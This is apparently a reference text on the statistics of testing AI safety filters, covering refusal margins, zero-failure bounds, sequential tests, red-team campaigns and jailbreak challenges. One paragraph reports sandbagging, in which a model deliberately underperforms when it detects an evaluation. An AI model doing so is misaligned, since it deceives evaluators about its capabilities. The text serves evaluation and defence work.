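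A developer may want to show that a filter adds less than 0.5 percentage points of refusals. Sharma and colleagues capped added refusals at 0.5 points when they set their thresholds on WildChat conversations, so the same figure is a natural margin for their production test. If the true rate of extra blocks were exactly 0.5%, the filter would add an average of 25 blocks in 5,000 conversations. It would add the observed 19 or fewer in about 13% of samples, so p = 0.13 and the test does not show that the true rate is below the margin. The one-sided upper confidence bound is 0.56%, which is also too high. The filter would have passed with 16 or fewer extra blocks (calculated for this reference).

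If the 19 blocks came from a single set of conversations, they show that the filter adds refusals, but not that the increase is less than 0.5 points. An ordinary significance test checks only whether there is an increase.

The sample size depends on the gap between the margin, m, and the true increase, δ. For two separate samples, the earlier formula for comparing two filters still applies, with (m − δ)² as its denominator.

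If the developer judges the same conversations with and without the filter, and the filter can only add refusals, the number of conversations is approximately

n = (1.645√(m(1 − m)) + 0.842√(δ(1 − δ)))² / (m − δ)².

The table applies both formulas to a margin of 0.5 points.

| True increase in refusals | Conversations needed if each is judged with and without the filter | Conversations needed in each of two separate samples, with a 1% baseline |
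|---|---|---|
| 0.10 points | about 1,270 | about 8,030 |
| 0.25 points | about 4,000 | about 22,000 |
| 0.38 points | about 19,600 | about 101,000 |

(All figures are for a one-sided 5% level and 80% power, and are calculated for this reference.)

If the researchers judged each conversation both ways, 5,000 conversations were enough to show that a true increase of 0.25 points was below the margin. For a true increase of 0.38 points, they would have needed almost four times as many. If the true increase equals the margin, no sample is large enough to show that it is smaller.

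In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss experiments that measure *harmful capability uplift*, which is how much an AI model increases a person's ability to cause harm. They argue that missing a dangerous effect is worse than a false alarm, and recommend at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect that would be a safety concern. In a one-sided test at the 5% level, this takes about 75% more cases than 80% power does (calculated for this reference).

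### Testing whether two filters perform alike

Vaccaro and colleagues also recommend that researchers follow up a non-significant result with an *equivalence test*, using bounds chosen in advance for their relevance to policy. An equivalence test checks whether a difference is small in both directions. This is useful when a developer wants to run experiments on a cheap copy of a filter and apply the results to the original, because a copy that performed much better would be as misleading as one that performed much worse.

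The usual method is *two one-sided tests*. The null hypothesis of the first is that the copy's miss rate is lower than the original's by at least the margin m, and that of the second is that it is higher by at least m. The developer claims equivalence only if both tests reject at the 5% level. This is the same as checking that a 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −m and +m. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% error at its own end. No Bonferroni correction is needed, because the claim requires both tests to reject.

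Showing equivalence takes a larger sample than showing non-inferiority. If the two filters truly perform alike, each one-sided test needs 90% power for both one-sided tests to succeed 80% of the time. The multiplier in the formula for separate samples then rises from 2.487 to 1.645 + 1.282 = 2.927. If both filters miss 5% of harmful prompts and the margin is two percentage points, the developer needs about 2,030 prompts per filter, compared with about 1,470 for a non-inferiority test with the same margin (calculated for this reference).

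A failed equivalence test doesn't by itself show that the filters differ by more than the margin, because the result may be inconclusive.

### A trial of novices in a biology laboratory

Inconclusive results also matter when deciding whether a model needs a filter at all. A biology filter is more useful if the unfiltered model would substantially help people do dangerous work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied this question in a randomized trial from June to August 2025, which they describe in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work on five tasks that together model producing a virus. The virus they used does not cause disease.

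The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to a group that could use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers, and 76 to a group that had only the internet. The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with AI access cutting the success rate to about a quarter of what it would otherwise be, or raising it to more than two and a half times that level.

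The interval is so wide because only nine people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and about 75 people per group would have given 90% power to detect that difference. They describe the trial as underpowered. They calculate that, at the success rate observed in the internet group, it had 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73% power to detect a tripling. It was also a *superiority* trial, designed to detect a benefit from AI, so it had no margin below which a benefit would count as too small to matter.

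Several other measures favored the AI group. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (p = 0.059). The gap was larger among participants who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, where 79.7% of the AI group and 62.5% of the internet group succeeded (p = 0.025). The researchers also divided the later tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group completed the step.

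After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI access multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. The 95% credible interval, which contains the true value with 95% probability if the model's assumptions are right, runs from 0.74 to 2.62. Under the model, the probability that AI access helps at all is 85.5%. A modest benefit is therefore more likely than none, but the interval also includes no benefit.

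Hong and colleagues write in their abstract that the AI models "did not substantially increase" how often novices completed complex procedures. Whether the data support this depends on what counts as substantial. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold increase as an example of an effect that would be a safety concern. Hong and colleagues' intervals exclude an average effect that large, but not a doubling.

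The size of the trial largely determined which increases it could rule out. If AI made no difference and 6.6% of each group succeeded, a trial would need roughly 70 people per group to rule out a fivefold increase with 80% power, and roughly 360 per group to rule out a doubling. These numbers were calculated for this reference and are approximate because there are so few successes.

The trial therefore doesn't settle whether these models needed biology filters. If AI access gave novices no advantage, a filter would inconvenience legitimate biologists without making novices less dangerous. If it raised their success rate 2.6-fold, a filter could prevent a good deal of harm. Citing the 5.2% and 6.6% as proof that filters are unnecessary is the same mistake as treating a non-significant rise in refusals as no rise. Hong and colleagues also warn against using their results to estimate worst-case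 risk, because models and people's skill in using them keep improving.

### Are margins arbitrary?

The margin in these tests is arbitrary, which is a common objection to them. Nothing in the data makes 0.5 points of extra refusals acceptable and 0.6 points unacceptable. But a developer can't avoid the choice by leaving the margin out. If they accept a filter because it caused no significant rise in refusals, they are in effect using the smallest rise the test could reliably detect as the margin. The amount of harm they tolerate then depends on the testing budget. With separate samples and a baseline of 1%, a test with 5,000 conversations per sample has 80% power to detect a rise of about 0.64 points. With 500 conversations per sample, the figure is about 2.7 points (calculated for this reference).

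It is better to base the margin on consequences. On a service with a million legitimate conversations a day, a rise of 0.5 percentage points in the refusal rate means 5,000 more refusals a day. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the filter prevents. A filter that stops most jailbreaks can justify more refusals than one that barely improves on the model's own training.

The developer also has to decide which users to measure refusals for. In the tests by Sharma and colleagues, the filter raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on general traffic but by 3.4 points on chemistry queries. It wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad set of exam-style questions, and 26.05% of those in GPQA, a much harder set. A filter could meet a 0.5-point margin on all traffic and still seriously hinder professional chemists. A developer who cares about such users needs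 a separate margin for them, and enough of their conversations to test it.

People who disagree about the margin can still use the same interval. If the interval for the production test is 0.23% to 0.59%, the filter misses a margin of 0.2 points and meets a margin of one point, and the result is inconclusive for a margin of 0.5 points. This also helps to explain why two groups of Anthropic researchers described the same rise of 0.38 points differently. Sharma and colleagues presented it as compatible with deployment, and Cunningham and colleagues presented it as an obstacle. They disagree about how many refusals are acceptable, which a significance test can't resolve.

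However, a developer who sees an upper bound of 0.56% can then announce a margin of 0.6 points and declare success, so the developer has to record the margin before the data come in. Small increases can also accumulate if a developer compares each new filter only with the previous one. Five updates that each add 0.4 points could all meet a 0.5-point margin while refusals rise by two points in total. Comparing every version with the same original baseline prevents this.

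## What a test with no failures establishes

If a filter blocks every harmful prompt in a test, its observed miss rate is zero, but its true miss rate probably isn't. A clean result only puts an upper limit on the true rate, and that limit is lower when the test includes more prompts.

A developer can turn this into a one-sided test whose null hypothesis is that the failure rate is at or above a fixed limit. This is much like a non-inferiority test, with the limit in place of the margin. The arithmetic is the same whether a failure is a missed prompt, a harmful output from the whole system or a wrongly blocked request.

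### How many clean cases a claim needs

If the true failure rate is p and the cases are independent, each case passes with probability 1 − p, and all n pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A filter that misses exactly 1% of harmful prompts would get through 100 of them without a miss 37% of the time (calculated for this reference), so 100 clean prompts are poor evidence that the rate is below 1%. To bring that probability down to 5%, the developer needs

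n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, a test needs 299 independent cases with no failures (2.996 / 0.01005 = 298.1, rounded up). For a limit of 0.1%, it needs 2,995.

Kaur calls the probability that a system with a given failure rate produces a clean sheet the *false-certification probability*.

| True failure rate | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
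|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 0.001% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

Seven of the eight public suites in Kaur's audit are large enough to support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%, although none of them could reliably detect a drop from 1% to 0.5%. Even the largest suite, with 2,100 prompts, is too small to support a claim that the rate is below 0.1%.

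### The rule of three and the exact bound

The same equation gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean test. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

When n is large, this is very close to 3/n, because −ln 0.05 is 2.996. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained this *rule of three* to doctors in a 1983 article, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues repeated it for surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), when some surgeons were claiming series of operations without a death or complication. They recommend the rule for more than 30 cases. With 30 cases it gives 10%, close to the exact bound of 9.5%, but with 10 cases it gives 30%, while the exact bound is 26% (calculated for this reference).

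Suppose a system produces no harmful output on 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench. The upper bound on the failure rate is 0.57%, or about one failure in 174. The data are therefore compatible with about 5,700 failures in a million harmful requests like those tested. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have a 44% chance of at least one success (calculated for this reference).

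Some software reports a two-sided 95% interval even when there were no failures. For n prompts, the upper end of that interval is about 3.7/n, because the calculation allows only a 2.5% error on each side. With no failures in 520 prompts, the upper end is 0.71% (calculated for this reference). A published bound is hard to interpret unless the developer says whether it is one-sided or two-sided.

### Allowing for a failure

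These bounds come from the *Clopper-Pearson interval*, which also applies to tests with failures. For k observed failures, the one-sided 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which k or fewer failures would occur 5% of the time. In a test of 520 prompts, one failure instead of none raises the bound from 0.57% to 0.91% (calculated for this reference).

A developer can plan for this by allowing a failure in advance and testing more cases. With one failure allowed, the number of cases n must satisfy

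(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05.

For a limit of 1%, that takes 473 cases instead of 299, but a good filter is less likely to fail the test through bad luck.

| Failures allowed | Cases for a 1% limit | Cases for a 0.1% limit | Chance that a filter with a 0.1% failure rate passes the 1% test | Chance that a filter with a 0.5% failure rate passes the 1% test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 | 74% | 22% |
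| 1 | 473 | 4,742 | 92% | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 6,294 | 97% | 39% |

(Except for the 299 and 2,995, all figures in this table are calculated for this reference.)

The zero-failure test needs the fewest cases to support a claim, but a filter is likely to pass only if its failure rate is far below the permitted rate. A filter with half the permitted rate fails the test about four times in five. To give that filter an 80% chance of passing, the developer would need to run about 1,940 cases and allow up to 12 failures (calculated for this reference).

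The developer has to choose the number of allowed failures before testing. If the developer plans for 299 cases with no failures, but responds to a single failure by extending the test to 473 cases and allowing one failure in total, the filter gets a second chance to pass. A filter with a true failure rate of 1% would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5% (calculated for this reference).

### What a bound leaves out

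The rule of three ignores everything known before the test. Hanley and Lippman-Hand gave the example of a contrast agent, which radiologists inject to make scans clearer. The old agent causes a serious reaction in about 0.15% of patients, and none of the first 167 patients given a new agent has reacted. The rule gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the new agent's risk, twelve times the old agent's. Few radiologists would conclude that the new agent might well be twelve times as dangerous.

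*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) uses this example to argue for a Bayesian analysis, which starts from a *prior*, a probability distribution for the rate chosen before the test, and updates it with the data. Its prior is centred on the old agent's risk, with a 95% chance that the new agent's risk is below five times that level. After 167 patients without a reaction, the average estimate of the risk falls to 0.022%, with a 95% chance that the risk is below 0.11%.

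This result depends heavily on the prior. Several standard priors are meant to add no information, and they usually give similar answers, but not when there are zero failures. The uniform prior gives almost the same 1.8% as the rule of three, while the Jeffreys prior gives about 1.1% (calculated for this reference). Winkler and colleagues conclude that the analyst should use a prior that reflects real knowledge. For a filter that faces new attacks, however, past experience may be a poor guide, and a developer who has worked on the filter for a year may be too optimistic about it. A confidence bound doesn't depend on such judgments, so outsiders can check it more easily.

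A cautious bound on one quantity can also produce an incautious estimate of another. Smith's newborn daughter was the first to test positive in an experimental blood-screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The disorder affects about 1 in 250,000 newborns. Using the rule-of-three bound as the test's false-positive rate gives a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder. Using the average rate from a Bayesian analysis that drew on medical experts gives 5.3%, almost three times as high. Assuming more false positives makes a real illness seem less likely. In the same way, a developer who uses an upper bound on a filter's false-positive rate can underestimate the chance that a flagged user is dangerous.

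A related problem is that combining several bounds compounds their pessimism beyond the 5% level, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns. Suppose a developer tests ten kinds of harm with 300 prompts each and sees no failures. The upper bound on each failure rate is about 1%, so the average of the ten bounds is also about 1%. But if all ten rates were that high, ten tests without a failure would be very unlikely. Taken together, the 3,000 clean prompts put an upper bound of about 0.1% on the average rate (calculated for this reference).

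### How much a clean result should change a belief

A bound shows which failure rates remain plausible. Kaur asks how much a test with no failures should raise someone's confidence that a system is safe, and calls the largest possible increase under a given testing budget the *evidential ceiling*.

The calculation compares an elevated failure rate with an acceptable one. Kaur usually takes the acceptable rate to be half the elevated rate, since developers often claim to have halved a risk. The *likelihood ratio* of a clean result is the probability of that result at the elevated rate divided by its probability at the acceptable rate:

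[(1 − elevated rate) / (1 − acceptable rate)]ⁿ.

Multiplying the prior odds that the rate is elevated by this ratio gives the new odds. For 520 clean prompts and rates of 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is 0.073. Someone who had thought the two rates equally likely should now put the probability of the 1% rate at about 7% (calculated for this reference).

If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77, and the same person's probability falls only from 50% to about 44%. A clean result was likely at either rate, so it hardly distinguishes them. For rare harms the ratio is approximately e^(−np/2), where p is the elevated rate. If n stays the same, the ratio approaches 1 as p falls, and a ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence. For a harm ten times rarer, the developer has to test ten times as many prompts to get equally strong evidence.

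| Elevated failure rate | Clean prompts needed to halve the odds | To cut the odds tenfold | To cut the odds a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

The standard of evidence a developer chooses depends on how harmful an unsafe release would be compared with a delay. Once the developer has fixed that standard and the largest test it can run, even a perfect result cannot meet the standard if the failure rate in question is too low. Kaur assumes that a developer can run at most 100,000 independent prompts. A clean result can then halve the odds only if the elevated rate is above about 0.0014%, or 14 in a million. To cut the odds tenfold, the rate has to be above about 0.0046% (the second figure is calculated for this reference).

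For categories below the boundary, Kaur recommends that developers stop enlarging their prompt sets and rely on other kinds of evidence. Kaur does not claim that any particular category, such as help with biological weapons, is below it, and nobody has measured the underlying rates well enough to know.

The table depends on the acceptable rate chosen. With an elevated rate of 1%, cutting the odds tenfold takes 458 prompts if the acceptable rate is 0.5%, but 255 (calculated for this reference) if it is 0.1%, because a much safer system is more likely to produce a clean result. Lowering the acceptable rate, even to zero, can reduce the boundary by at most a factor of two. Moving it closer to the elevated rate can raise the boundary much more. If the acceptable rate is 0.9%, the same tenfold cut takes about 2,280 prompts, five times as many as in the table (calculated for this reference).

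Rescoring that only relabels or summarises the same passes and failures adds no information, so it can't get around the ceiling. A stricter grader that also counts borderline answers as failures can help, since it makes failures more common and may lift a category above the boundary. But the developer then has evidence about borderline answers, and needs a reason to believe that a system that produces few of them also produces few of the worst answers.

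### When one failure outweighs a clean sheet

Kaur shows that, with a fixed set of prompts, whether a single failure is stronger evidence than any number of successes depends on how common failures would be if the system were unsafe. People often assume that the failure is always stronger. The table shows the effect of each result of a 520-prompt test, again with an acceptable failure rate half the elevated one.

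| Elevated failure rate | No failures | One failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | odds of the elevated rate fall 13.7-fold | odds fall 6.8-fold |
| 0.5% | odds fall 3.7-fold | odds fall 1.8-fold |
| 0.1% | odds fall 1.3-fold | odds rise 1.5-fold |
| 0.01% | odds fall 1.03-fold | odds rise 1.9-fold |

(Converted for this reference from Kaur's figures, which are in bits.)

If the elevated rate is 1%, the tester would expect about five failures, compared with between two and three at the acceptable rate. Observing only one therefore favours the acceptable rate, though less strongly than observing none. If the elevated rate is 0.01%, the tester expects no failures at either rate. Observing none is then almost no evidence for the acceptable rate, while observing one nearly doubles the odds of the elevated rate. One failure can't more than double those odds, because failures are only twice as common at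 the elevated rate.

A clean result and a single failure are equally strong evidence at a failure rate of about 0.69/n, which is 0.13% for 520 prompts. Below this rate, one failure is the stronger evidence. At twice this rate, about 0.27%, one failure is no evidence either way, and above that it is evidence in the system's favour. A larger test lowers all these rates, so a clean result is informative for a wider range of harms.

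One reproduced failure almost settles whether a system can produce a certain output at all, provided the testers have ruled out a mistake. No number of clean results can show that it can't, since the system may fail only very rarely or under conditions that nobody tried. Kaur warns against confusing this question with how often the system fails, which can make a single failure look many times more informative about the failure rate than it is.

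### Stopping a test early

A tester can also use the likelihood ratio to decide when to stop. Abraham Wald developed the *sequential probability ratio test* for quality control in manufacturing. The tester chooses an unacceptable failure rate and an acceptable one, updates the likelihood ratio after every case, and stops as soon as the evidence for one of them is strong enough.

Suppose the unacceptable failure rate is 1% and the good rate is 0.1%. The ratio of the likelihood at the good rate to the likelihood at the unacceptable rate starts at 1. Each pass multiplies it by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and each failure multiplies it by 0.1. The tester accepts the filter when the ratio reaches 20 and rejects it when the ratio falls to 1/20. These thresholds limit the chance of accepting a filter at the unacceptable rate, and of rejecting one at the good rate, to at most 5% each.

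A filter with no failures reaches 20 after 332 cases. One failure means it needs about 254 more passes, and two early failures end the test. The test takes about 420 cases on average if the true failure rate is 0.1%, and about 255 if it is 1%. A fixed-size test with the same limits on both errors needs 628 cases and allows two failures, so at a true rate of 0.1% the sequential test uses about a third fewer cases on average. But a single run can be much longer than the fixed-size test. A filter that failed three times at long intervals could need nearly 1,100 cases (all figures in this example are calculated for this reference).

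In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi (2026) apply this method to claims that an AI model lacks a dangerous capability. They report that it needs up to 40% fewer trials on average than a fixed test when the capability is truly absent. A saving that large is plausible, but it depends on which fixed test is used for comparison. The sequential test in the example saves nothing over the 299-case test with no failures allowed, which is already short because it accepts a high risk of failing a filter that is good but not excellent. A tester can also stop the 299-case test at the first failure, which shortens it to about 95 cases on average for a filter with a 1% failure rate (calculated for this reference).

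Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also applied their methods to published evaluation data. They found that several widely cited reports of missing capabilities had too little statistical power at the thresholds implied by the reports' policy claims. A test with 50 trials and no successes puts an upper bound of 5.8% on the success rate (calculated for this reference), so it can't support a claim that the model succeeds less than 1% of the time, however well designed the test is.

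Evaluators usually test for several capabilities at once, and Bukkapatnam and Karuturi provide corrections for this. If a developer tests ten kinds of harm and wants at most a 5% chance of wrongly clearing any of them, a Bonferroni correction raises the number of clean cases needed for each kind from 299 to 528 (calculated for this reference). As with an equivalence test, the correction is unnecessary if the developer will release the filter only if it passes every test.

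### Testers who adapt, and why they need a positive control

All these calculations assume that the cases are independent, but each attempt in a red-team campaign builds on the last. Kaur therefore counts the whole campaign as one trial, even if an expert sends a hundred prompts. A second trial requires a different tester who starts without knowing what the first one learned.

When each campaign counts as one trial, the number of trials is usually very small. If five independent campaigns all fail to defeat a filter, the 95% upper bound on the share of such campaigns that would succeed is 45%. Showing with the same confidence that fewer than 5% would succeed requires 59 campaigns with no successes (calculated for this reference).

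A single red-team campaign can provide as much evidence as thousands of prompts if the testers are good at telling a weak filter from a strong one. Suppose a team defeats 90% of unacceptable filters and 10% of acceptable ones. If it cannot defeat a new filter, the likelihood ratio is (1 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.1), or 1/9, so the odds that the filter is unacceptable fall ninefold. A fixed set would need about 4,400 prompts with no failures to provide as much evidence that the filter's failure rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%.

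A high success rate alone doesn't make a team's failure informative. If the team defeats 90% of unacceptable filters but also 85% of acceptable ones, five failed campaigns cut the odds that a filter is unacceptable only 7.6-fold, which is less than one failed campaign by the more discriminating team does. If it defeats 90% of both, its failures carry no information about whether a filter is acceptable. Kaur chose these percentages as illustrations and did not measure them.

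To estimate how often testers would defeat an unacceptable filter, the developer needs a *positive control*, a system known to fail. This could be an older filter with documented weaknesses, or a version the developer has deliberately weakened. If the testers can't defeat the control either, their failure to defeat the new filter is little evidence that the new filter is acceptable. Kaur writes that AI laboratories routinely build such systems but almost never report how often testers defeated them.

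The result of a test depends on how much time the testers have as well as how skilled they are. If Anthropic had ended its public challenge after five days, it would have recorded no complete successes. A control, in which the testers attack a system known to be weak, shows how long they need to break it, and so whether a campaign was long enough for a result of no failures to mean much.

The control also needs repeated campaigns. If a team defeats it in nine of ten campaigns, the observed success rate is 90%, but the 95% lower bound is 61%. At 61%, with the team's success rate against acceptable filters still at 10%, one failed campaign against the new filter divides the odds that it is unacceptable by about 2.3 instead of 9 (calculated for this reference). The success rate against acceptable filters is even harder to measure, because the developer first has to know that a filter is acceptable.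 Kaur suggests using an upper bound for that rate, which may understate the strength of the evidence.

Even a good control can't show that testers would find an unfamiliar weakness. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that testing can prove a capability exists but can't establish an upper limit on what a system can do. In their main example, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the software flaws of one type in a security benchmark. When other researchers gave it better tools and instructions, it exploited 71% with a single attempt and all of them with several. A larger sample in the first test would have made the 5% estimate more precise, but no less misleading about what the model could do.

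Barnett and Thiergart think testers can, in principle, assess misuse by people. Testers need to find everything that attackers could get the system to do, rather than everything it could do. They have an advantage if they get access that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training. A filter's developer could similarly show testers the classifier's scores. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that current evaluations meet this standard, and think that matching the resources of a hostile state would be especially hard.

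AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, has proposed a template for arguing that a system is not capable enough to be dangerous. The developer presents negative test results and explains why the testing was sufficient, for example by giving evidence that the testers followed best practice for drawing out the system's abilities. AISI considers this a good argument for systems with low enough capabilities, but has less confidence in it as results approach the danger threshold.

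Some models can also deliberately underperform when they detect a test, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Kaur notes that a positive control then overstates the testers' ability to find weaknesses, because the control may have revealed its weaknesses while the real target hid its own. More tests may not help if the model makes one decision about how to behave under evaluation, because all its answers then follow from that decision and reveal little else.

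Kaur concedes that the mathematics is elementary and that the assumed failure rates are "defensible rather than authoritative". The exact values don't affect the paper's conclusion that fixed prompt sets can support claims about 1% rates but are far too small for 0.01% rates. Its boundary for the rarest harms is less secure, because it assumes that the number of trials needed must grow in proportion to the harm's rarity. Adaptive testers might need fewer trials than that, and Kaur considers this the most important open question about the result.

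## What counts as an independent and representative test

The usual formulas for sample sizes and confidence bounds assume that test cases are independent, that they resemble the cases the filter will face in use, and that each result is labelled correctly. If the cases are not independent, a test of 1,000 prompts may carry no more information than 300 independent ones. If they are unrepresentative or mislabelled, the test may give a precise estimate of a rate that differs from the filter's actual error rate in use.

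### Paraphrases of the same request

Test writers often start from a few dozen templates and vary the wording of each. A filter that catches one version of a request will probably catch the others, so another paraphrase adds less information than a new request would. The *design effect* measures how much the overlap inflates the variance of the result. With m prompts per template, it is

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

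Here ρ is the *intra-cluster correlation*. It is 0 if results within a template are no more alike than results from different templates, and 1 if all prompts from a template give the same result. The *effective sample size* is the number of prompts divided by the design effect, which is the number of independent cases that would give as much information as the full set of prompts.

In an example from Kaur, each template has 25 paraphrases and the correlation within a template is 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4, so 1,000 prompts from 40 templates have an effective sample size of about 294. A comparison that needs 3,679 independent prompts per version would need about 12,500 of these paraphrased prompts per version (calculated for this reference).

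Adding paraphrases barely increases the effective size of the test set. With 100 paraphrases for each of the 40 templates, the set grows to 4,000 prompts, but its effective size only rises from 294 to 367. No number of paraphrases can bring it above 400. If the developer instead writes 120 more templates with 25 paraphrases each, the set also grows to 4,000 prompts, but its effective size rises to 1,176 (calculated for this reference).

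The design effect is an approximation, and Kaur warns against putting the effective sample size into the exact formula for a confidence bound. A filter that misses 1% of harmful prompts would catch all 300 prompts in an independent set 4.9% of the time. If the 300 prompts come from 12 templates, with a correlation of 0.1 within each template, that probability rises to 23% under the beta-binomial model, a standard model for clustered results. Treating the set as 88 independent prompts gives 41%, which is too pessimistic. Under the beta-binomial model, the developer would need 625 prompts from 25 templates to bring the probability of no misses below 5% (calculated for this reference).

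The correlation of 0.1 is only an illustration. A developer can estimate the real value from the test results, but Kaur finds that almost no published disclosure reports it.

### Several answers to the same prompt

Results are also correlated when a tester samples several answers to each prompt. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, an older Anthropic model. The card reports that 4 of 328 prompts produced an answer more harmful than a reference refusal. That is 1.2%, with an exact 95% confidence interval from 0.33% to 3.09%.

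However, Anthropic sampled five answers to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, and the card does not give the number of harmful answers. If a single harmful answer was enough for a prompt to count, there were between 4 and 20 harmful answers, a rate of 0.24% to 1.2% per answer (calculated for this reference). The rate per answer describes the chance that a user who asks once gets a harmful answer, while the rate per prompt is closer to the chance for someone who asks five times.

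In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) measured how much a model's answers to the same prompt vary. Larsen gave 876 harmful prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench to four small open models and collected 20 answers to each prompt. The random seed and the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects word choice, varied between answers. A language model labeled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts had answers with different labels.

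Larsen checked how often a smaller sample of answers from one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, gave the same verdict as the majority of all 20 answers.

| Answers sampled per prompt | Agreement with the 20-answer verdict |
|---|---|
| 1 | 92.5% |
| 3 | 95.1% |
| 5 | 96.3% |
| 10 | 97.8% |

These figures slightly overstate how reliable small samples are, because Larsen drew the samples from the same 20 answers that determined the verdict. Reliability also depends on temperature. One answer matched the majority of five in 98.7% of cases at temperature zero, but in only 90.3% at temperature 1.0. Beyer and colleagues point out that in most robustness tests the model always picks its most likely next word, as it does at temperature zero, while real chatbots usually don't. Such tests can make a system look safer and more consistent than it is in use.

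One answer per prompt is enough to estimate the average failure rate per answer without bias. A developer who collects 1,000 answers gets a more precise estimate from 1,000 prompts than from 100 prompts with ten answers each. But one answer doesn't reliably show whether a particular prompt is safe. Judging a prompt by the majority of its answers can also mislead. A prompt with 12 refusals and 8 harmful answers counts as refused, even though an attacker would need only about 2.5 attempts on average to get a harmful answer.

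### What retries do to a low failure rate

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A filter that rarely fails on a single attempt may therefore provide little protection against a persistent user.

The average rate at which prompts get through a filter doesn't determine the risk from retries. If every attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who sends the same prompt 100 times succeeds at least once about 63% of the time. If instead 1 prompt in 100 always gets through and the other 99 never do, the average is still 1%, but an attacker who picks a prompt at random succeeds only 1% of the time, however often they resend it. To find out where a real system lies between these extremes, the developer has to send the same prompts repeatedly.

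Larsen's results lie in between. Most prompts always got a refusal. Among the 454 combinations of prompt and model that produced full compliance at least once, the median expected number of attempts before the first success was two. Many of the least stable prompts asked for copyrighted text, and Larsen tested models without a separate filter, so the figure may not apply to more dangerous requests or to filtered systems. Attackers can also switch prompts, so a test that only repeats fixed prompts may understate what they can achieve.

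Beyer and colleagues argue that researchers should separate attacks that get one attempt from attacks that continue until something works. Repeated attempts also give the grader more chances to make a mistake. If a grader has a 1% chance of labeling each harmless answer as harmful, and its errors are independent, 100 attempts against a system that never gives a harmful answer will produce at least one apparent success 63% of the time (calculated for this reference). Beyer and colleagues therefore recommend checking apparent successes, particularly for attacks with many attempts.

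### Who took part in a red-team campaign, and for how long

Human testers learn from each attempt, which is why Kaur counts a whole campaign as one trial. The number of queries measures how hard the testers worked, and shouldn't be used as the sample size. Two exercises by Anthropic, in which outsiders attacked filters protecting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, show how much depends on the choice of unit. One was a bug bounty, which pays people for finding flaws. The other was the public challenge of February 2025, which Anthropic called a demo. Anthropic's post gives these figures:

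| | Bug bounty on a prototype | Public demo of another version |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 | 339 |
| Who counted as a participant | People who sent at least 15 queries and were blocked at least three times | People who passed at least one question |
| Estimated effort | Over 3,000 hours in two months | About 3,700 hours in seven days |
| Forbidden questions | 10 | 8 |
| Universal jailbreaks | 0 | 1 |

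The 339 demo participants had more than 300,000 chats, so one universal jailbreak is about 3 per million chats, or 0.3% of participants. If all 13,960 people who used the demo count, the share falls to 0.007% (calculated for this reference). None of these denominators is obviously right. The 339 had already had some success against the system, and most of the 13,960 probably made little serious effort.

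The different outcomes of the bounty and the demo aren't good evidence that the demo version was weaker. At the demo's rate of one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, the bounty participants would have had about a 44% chance of finding none in 3,000 hours (calculated for this reference). The bounty's prototype also refused far more legitimate requests than the demo version, and the two exercises used different numbers of questions.

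The demo's four complete successes all came on the sixth and seventh days. If successes had been equally likely at any time during the week, the chance of all four falling on those two days would have been 0.7% (calculated for this reference). Participants' chances probably rose as they learned about the filter. Anthropic also announced cash prizes on the third day, which may have attracted more effort. Either way, a single hourly failure rate doesn't show that the risk was higher later in the week.

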